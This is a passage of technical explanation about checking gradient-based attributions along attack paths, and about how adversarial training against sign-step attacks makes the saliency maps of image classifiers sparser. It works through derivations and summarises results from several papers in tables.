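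On an attack path, it's better to compare the predicted and actual changes after every step, because errors in opposite directions can cancel in the total. This takes little extra computation if the attack already evaluates the function at each point. On the ridge function, the predicted rise is 0.15 per step and the actual rise is 0.05. Keeping the sign of the difference shows whether the attribution gives too much credit or too little. It also helps to look at individual images. *Causal Integrated Gradients* reports the relative error, with its variation across random seeds, and the absolute error for each sample.

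The next check is to halve the step, which works best in two stages. The first stage adds a midpoint to every step of the existing path. If the scores change noticeably, the original steps were too long for accurate integration. The second stage reruns the attack with half the step size and about twice as many steps. If the scores change only at this stage, they depend on which path the attack took.

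Comparing each feature's total movement with its net change also helps. On the ridge function, x₂ moves a total of 1.0 and ends up where it started, which is a warning sign but not proof of an error. A feature that returns to its starting value can still receive real credit if other features change in the meantime. For example, with f = x₁x₂ and a path from (1, 0) to (1, 1), then (0, 1), then (0, 0), x₂ correctly receives 1 and x₁ receives −1.

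A final check is to repeat the attribution with normalised gradient steps and compare the two rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders are identical. Both versions should stop under the same condition, such as a change in the predicted class, or have the same total length. Sarpong and Commey cite a study of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, so a low value is not unusual. If the rankings differ, recording the scores after each step shows the distance at which they start to differ.

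The table applies the checks to both functions, starting from ten sign steps of 0.1 with start-of-step gradients.

| Check | Ramp function | Ridge function |
|---|---|---|
| Sum against change in output | 2.7 against 3.1 | 1.5 against 0.5 |
| Same path, each step split in two | 2.9 against 3.1, x₂ still first | 1.0 against 0.5, x₁ and x₂ tied |
| Normalised steps | x₁ first instead of x₂ | x₂ still first |

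On the ridge function, both kinds of step give the same wrong ranking, but either comparing the sum with the correct total or splitting the steps reveals the error. On the ramp function, the sum approaches the correct total as the steps get shorter, but the two kinds of step rank different features first. More computation can't resolve this difference, so the user has to decide how far each feature may reasonably move and choose a path that stays within that range.

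## Gradients of models trained against sign steps

Unlike taking the sign of an attribution map or of a step along a path, adversarial training changes the model itself. It uses sign steps to alter the training examples, which changes the model's weights and therefore the input gradient. For max-norm attacks, it acts as a penalty on the sum of the gradient's absolute values, which can concentrate the gradient on fewer features. Taking the sign of a finished map instead gives all its nonzero values the same magnitude. Adversarially trained image classifiers usually have sparser maps, but research has not shown that sparser maps are more faithful.

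### The loss after the worst sign step

For logistic regression, the penalty can be derived exactly. Let the label y be 1 or −1, and let the margin be y(w·x + b), which is positive when the model classifies x correctly. The loss is softplus(−y(w·x + b)), where softplus(z) = log(1 + eᶻ). The loss rises as the margin falls, so the attacker tries to minimize the margin.

A perturbation η changes the margin by y(w·η). With each feature capped at ε, the worst choice is η = −εy·sign(w), and the new margin is

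y(w·x + b) − εy²·w·sign(w) = y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁,

because y² is 1 for both labels. Training on the worst case therefore minimises the average of

softplus(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)).

Goodfellow and colleagues instead print softplus(y(ε‖w‖₁ − w·x − b)), which is right only for y = 1. They take the sign of the loss gradient to be −sign(w), but for y = −1 it is sign(w). With the weights of the running example, whose sum norm is 1.6, and ε = 0.25, a negative example with w·x + b = −1 has a loss of 0.313 before the attack and a worst-case loss of 0.437. The printed formula gives 0.220, which is lower than the loss before the attack, and minimizing it would favor large weights on every negative example. Software that computes the gradient of each example's loss avoids this error.

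### Why weak features lose their weights

With a learning rate of 1, one altered example changes weight i by

s·(yxᵢ − ε·sign(wᵢ)),

where s is the probability that the model gives to the wrong class after the attack. The first term moves the weight in the direction that fits the example. The second pulls every non-zero weight toward zero by the same amount, sε, whereas under a Euclidean limit the pull fades as the weight shrinks. A max-norm attack can therefore push small weights all the way to zero, while a Euclidean one mostly shrinks the large ones.

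Whether a weight survives adversarial training depends on how reliably its feature indicates the label. In *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018) first shift each feature so that its averages in the two classes are equally far from zero, on opposite sides. They then measure the feature's reliability by its strength aᵢ, the average of yxᵢ. If ε exceeds aᵢ, the attacker can move the feature enough that, on average, it indicates the wrong class.

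Their theorem covers single-layer models with a convex loss, such as logistic regression, and any group of features that is independent of the others once the label is known. If at least one weight in the group is non-zero, the average update satisfies

average growth of the weights ≤ s̄·(a − ε).

Here s̄ is the average slope of the loss, which for logistic regression is the average of s. The group's strength a counts as positive if the weights have the right signs, and both averages give larger weights more influence. The two sides become equal as the group's weights approach zero. With ε = 0.1, a small weight on a feature of strength 0.05 shrinks at 0.05s̄, while one on a feature of strength 0.3 grows at 0.2s̄. Both would grow in ordinary training. The theorem describes a single average update and does not show which weights remain at the end of training.

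### Differences from weight decay

Sum-norm weight decay adds λ‖w‖₁ to the loss, so its pull on each weight is always λ. In adversarial training the penalty is inside the softplus, so its pull fades as the model becomes confident. If the margin is still 5 after the attack, s is about 0.007 and the example hardly affects the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore consider weight decay the more pessimistic of the two. They add that this advantage is not guaranteed, since adversarial training worsens the fit of a model that already fits its data poorly.

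Weight decay also overestimates the attacker's power when there are several classes, because it treats each class score as if the attacker could perturb it separately. A single perturbation usually can't align with the weights of every class. Adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25 in a maxout network on MNIST, but a weight-decay coefficient of only 0.0025 on the first layer left the training error above 5%. Smaller coefficients let the network learn but did not improve its results on new digits.

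The 2014 experiments gave equal weight to the loss on original and FGSM-altered digits. Adversarial training reduced the maxout network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random changes of ±ε only reduced the error to 86.2%, so the direction of the changes mattered. The adversarially trained network's weights also looked more localised and easier to interpret. These results are mainly of historical interest because the 17.9% error was measured against a one-step attack, not PGD, and the weights were judged from printed images rather than by a measure of sparsity.

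### Measuring sparsity

Chalasani and colleagues measure sparsity with the Gini index, applied to the absolute attributions. If v₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ v₍d₎ are these values in increasing order, the index is

G = 1 − 2·Σₖ (v₍ₖ₎/‖v‖₁)·(d − k + 0.5)/d.

The index is 0 if all features have equal scores and close to 1 if one of many features has the entire total. The running example's gradient, (0.9, −0.3, 0.3, 0.1), has an index of 0.375, and its sign map has an index of 0. If training reduced each weight's size by 0.2, stopping at zero, the gradient would become (0.7, −0.1, 0.1, 0), with an index of 0.58. Reducing all weights by the same amount makes the gradient less equal because the small weights lose a larger share of their size.

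For single-layer models, sparse weights also produce sparse Integrated Gradients. Chalasani and colleagues prove that each feature's attribution is a share of the change in output proportional to (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)wᵢ, so a feature with zero weight has zero attribution.

Experiments tested the effect with convolutional networks on three image datasets and with logistic regression on two tables, one describing mushrooms and the other emails. The results below show the rise in the average Gini index for Integrated Gradients over ordinary training, and the loss of accuracy on unaltered data in percentage points.

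| Dataset | Rise in index, adversarial training | Accuracy lost | Rise in index, sum-norm weight decay | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.06 | 0.8 | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.06 | 4.7 | 0.008 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.081 | 0.57 | 0.022 | 1.51 |
| Mushroom | 0.06 | 2.5 | 0.06 | 2.6 |
| Spambase | 0.17 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.1 |

On the tabular datasets, weight decay did about as well as adversarial training, as the theory for single-layer models suggests. On images it did much worse, so the sparse attributions of deep networks probably don't come from sparse weights alone.

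### The penalty in deep networks

A small max-norm attack of size ε raises a deep network's loss by about ε‖g‖₁, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Training against the attack therefore directly penalises the L1 norm of g, whether or not the weights are sparse.

*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for two-layer ReLU networks. As the data and the network grow and ε shrinks, the trained networks approach a classifier with the lowest possible expected loss. Among such classifiers, this one minimises the average sum norm of the input gradient plus a measure of complexity. The proof requires weight decay to shrink at the same rate as ε, and it uses a variant of adversarial training that matches the usual one only for particular losses.

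Their experiments extend to deeper networks, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Training with larger ε gave gradients with a smaller sum norm and more entries below fixed thresholds. Shrinking all entries equally could produce both changes, but Hoyer sparsity, which doesn't depend on the gradient's overall scale, also rose. Neither weight decay nor training against Euclidean attacks increased Hoyer sparsity, which supports the explanation based on the max norm.

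The Hoyer sparsity of a gradient g is (√d − ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂)/(√d − 1), where d is the number of features. When d is large and no feature has a zero gradient, this is approximately 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between g and its sign vector. Taking the sign therefore rotates a sparser gradient by a larger angle, and applying it to the map of an adversarially trained model discards the concentration that the training produced.

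Adversarial training can reduce accuracy much more than it did in the 2018 experiments. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) found in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* that it raised the Gini index of plain gradients on CIFAR-10 from 0.49 to 0.68, but lowered accuracy from 90.9% to 80.5%. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the index rose only from 0.51 to 0.53, while accuracy fell from 96.3% to 70.8%.

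Adversarial training also doesn't always make maps cleaner. *Smaller is Better* (Suwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that it often produced noisier explanations for classifiers of American and German traffic signs, particularly at low resolution. Low resolution can't be the whole reason, since Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 also contain very small images. In the same experiments, pruning, which removes less important parts of a network, made the maps sparser and more faithful.

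### Tiny gradients during FGSM training

Sparse gradients can also make FGSM training unstable. In catastrophic overfitting, a model's accuracy under PGD collapses within one epoch (one pass through the training data), while its accuracy on FGSM examples continues to rise. *ZeroGrad* (Golgooni, Saberi et al., 2021) attributes this to gradient entries close to zero. As the model becomes more robust, more entries become tiny, and a small update to the weights can reverse their signs. Each reversal switches that pixel's full-sized FGSM perturbation between ε and −ε.

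On CIFAR-10, the perturbations and the network's weights both changed sharply in the epoch when accuracy collapsed. The ZeroGrad method prevented this change in the perturbations by setting the smallest 35% of gradient entries to zero before taking the sign. Because a small gradient can still have a stable sign, the MultiGrad method removes only the entries whose signs disagree between several random starting points near the image.

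The table gives accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack with ε = 8/255. The version of FGSM used here starts from a random point near each image and takes a step of 1.25ε on CIFAR-10, ε on CIFAR-100 and 0.875ε on SVHN.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, % | CIFAR-100, % | SVHN (house numbers), % |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with random start | 45.10 | 23.78 | 38.73 |
| ZeroGrad | 47.55 | 25.08 | 39.42 |
| MultiGrad | 47.85 | 25.31 | 43.66 |
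| Ten-step PGD | 50.04 | 26.79 | 52.08 |

With a step of 1.25ε on CIFAR-100, the FGSM version fell to 0%. On CIFAR-10, ZeroGrad took 22.6 minutes, almost exactly as long as FGSM, while ten-step PGD took 124.2 minutes. However, ZeroGrad had to remove 70% of the gradient entries on SVHN, where the improvement was small.

Golgooni and colleagues' experiments are more convincing than their theory. They differentiate the perturbation with respect to the weights and obtain an infinite term where a gradient entry is zero. FGSM training normally treats the perturbation as fixed during each update, so this term never enters the calculation. They also don't explain why a large change in the weights should destroy robustness.

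### Sparsity and faithfulness

A sparse map is easier to read, but it is faithful only if it marks the features that the model uses. Bhusal and colleagues tested faithfulness with ROAD, which removes the highest-ranked pixels, fills the gaps with estimates from the surrounding pixels, and measures how quickly accuracy falls. Higher scores are better. Each cell gives the score for ordinary training, then adversarial training.

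| Images and attribution method | Gini index | ROAD score |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, gradient | 0.54, 0.74 | 0.22, 0.21 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Integrated Gradients | 0.77, 0.83 | 0.32, 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient | 0.49, 0.68 | 0.20, 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients | 0.61, 0.71 | 0.42, 0.49 |
| ImageNette, gradient | 0.51, 0.53 | 0.13, 0.13 |
| ImageNette, Integrated Gradients | 0.63, 0.66 | 0.33, 0.40 |

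Sparsity rose most for plain gradients on Fashion-MNIST, but their ROAD score fell slightly. Integrated Gradients on ImageNette had one of the largest improvements in ROAD, although the Gini index rose by only 0.03. The comparison is also between different models, which may react differently to missing pixels even if their maps are equally good.

People nevertheless prefer the sparser maps. Bhusal and colleagues asked 65 graduate students to use a map to rate their trust in the classification. The average rating rose from 2.02 to 3.08 out of 5 with adversarial training, though some students called the sparser maps incomplete. The students could judge whether a map looked plausible, but not whether it described the network correctly.

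Tests that remove pixels and retrain a model give stronger evidence that adversarial training improves how well gradients rank pixels. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, the gradients of robust models separated useful from less useful pixels better than those of ordinary models, and the separation grew with the ε used in training. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) also found that training against stronger attacks improved the results of such tests, but accuracy fell almost steadily as the results improved.

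Sparsity is probably not the reason for this improvement. The first of these papers found the improvement in models robust to Euclidean attacks as well as in models robust to max-norm attacks, and in the second, Euclidean training lost less accuracy for the same quality in one of the two tests. But Lunk and colleagues found no increase in sparsity from Euclidean training. The comparison is indirect because the experiments used different models and measures, but it suggests that a gradient can become more informative without becoming sparser.

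Formal explanations avoid part of the problem. A formal explanation is a set of features that provably fixes the prediction, however the other features vary within a given limit, so a smaller one is still correct. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) found that an adversarially trained MNIST network tended to need smaller sets than an ordinary one. But the sets may be smaller only because the network resists changes to the remaining pixels, as it was trained to do.

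The benefits may also be limited to images. According to *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025), the features that adversarial training favours in other kinds of data may not match patterns people can recognise, and the training can make explanations less faithful.
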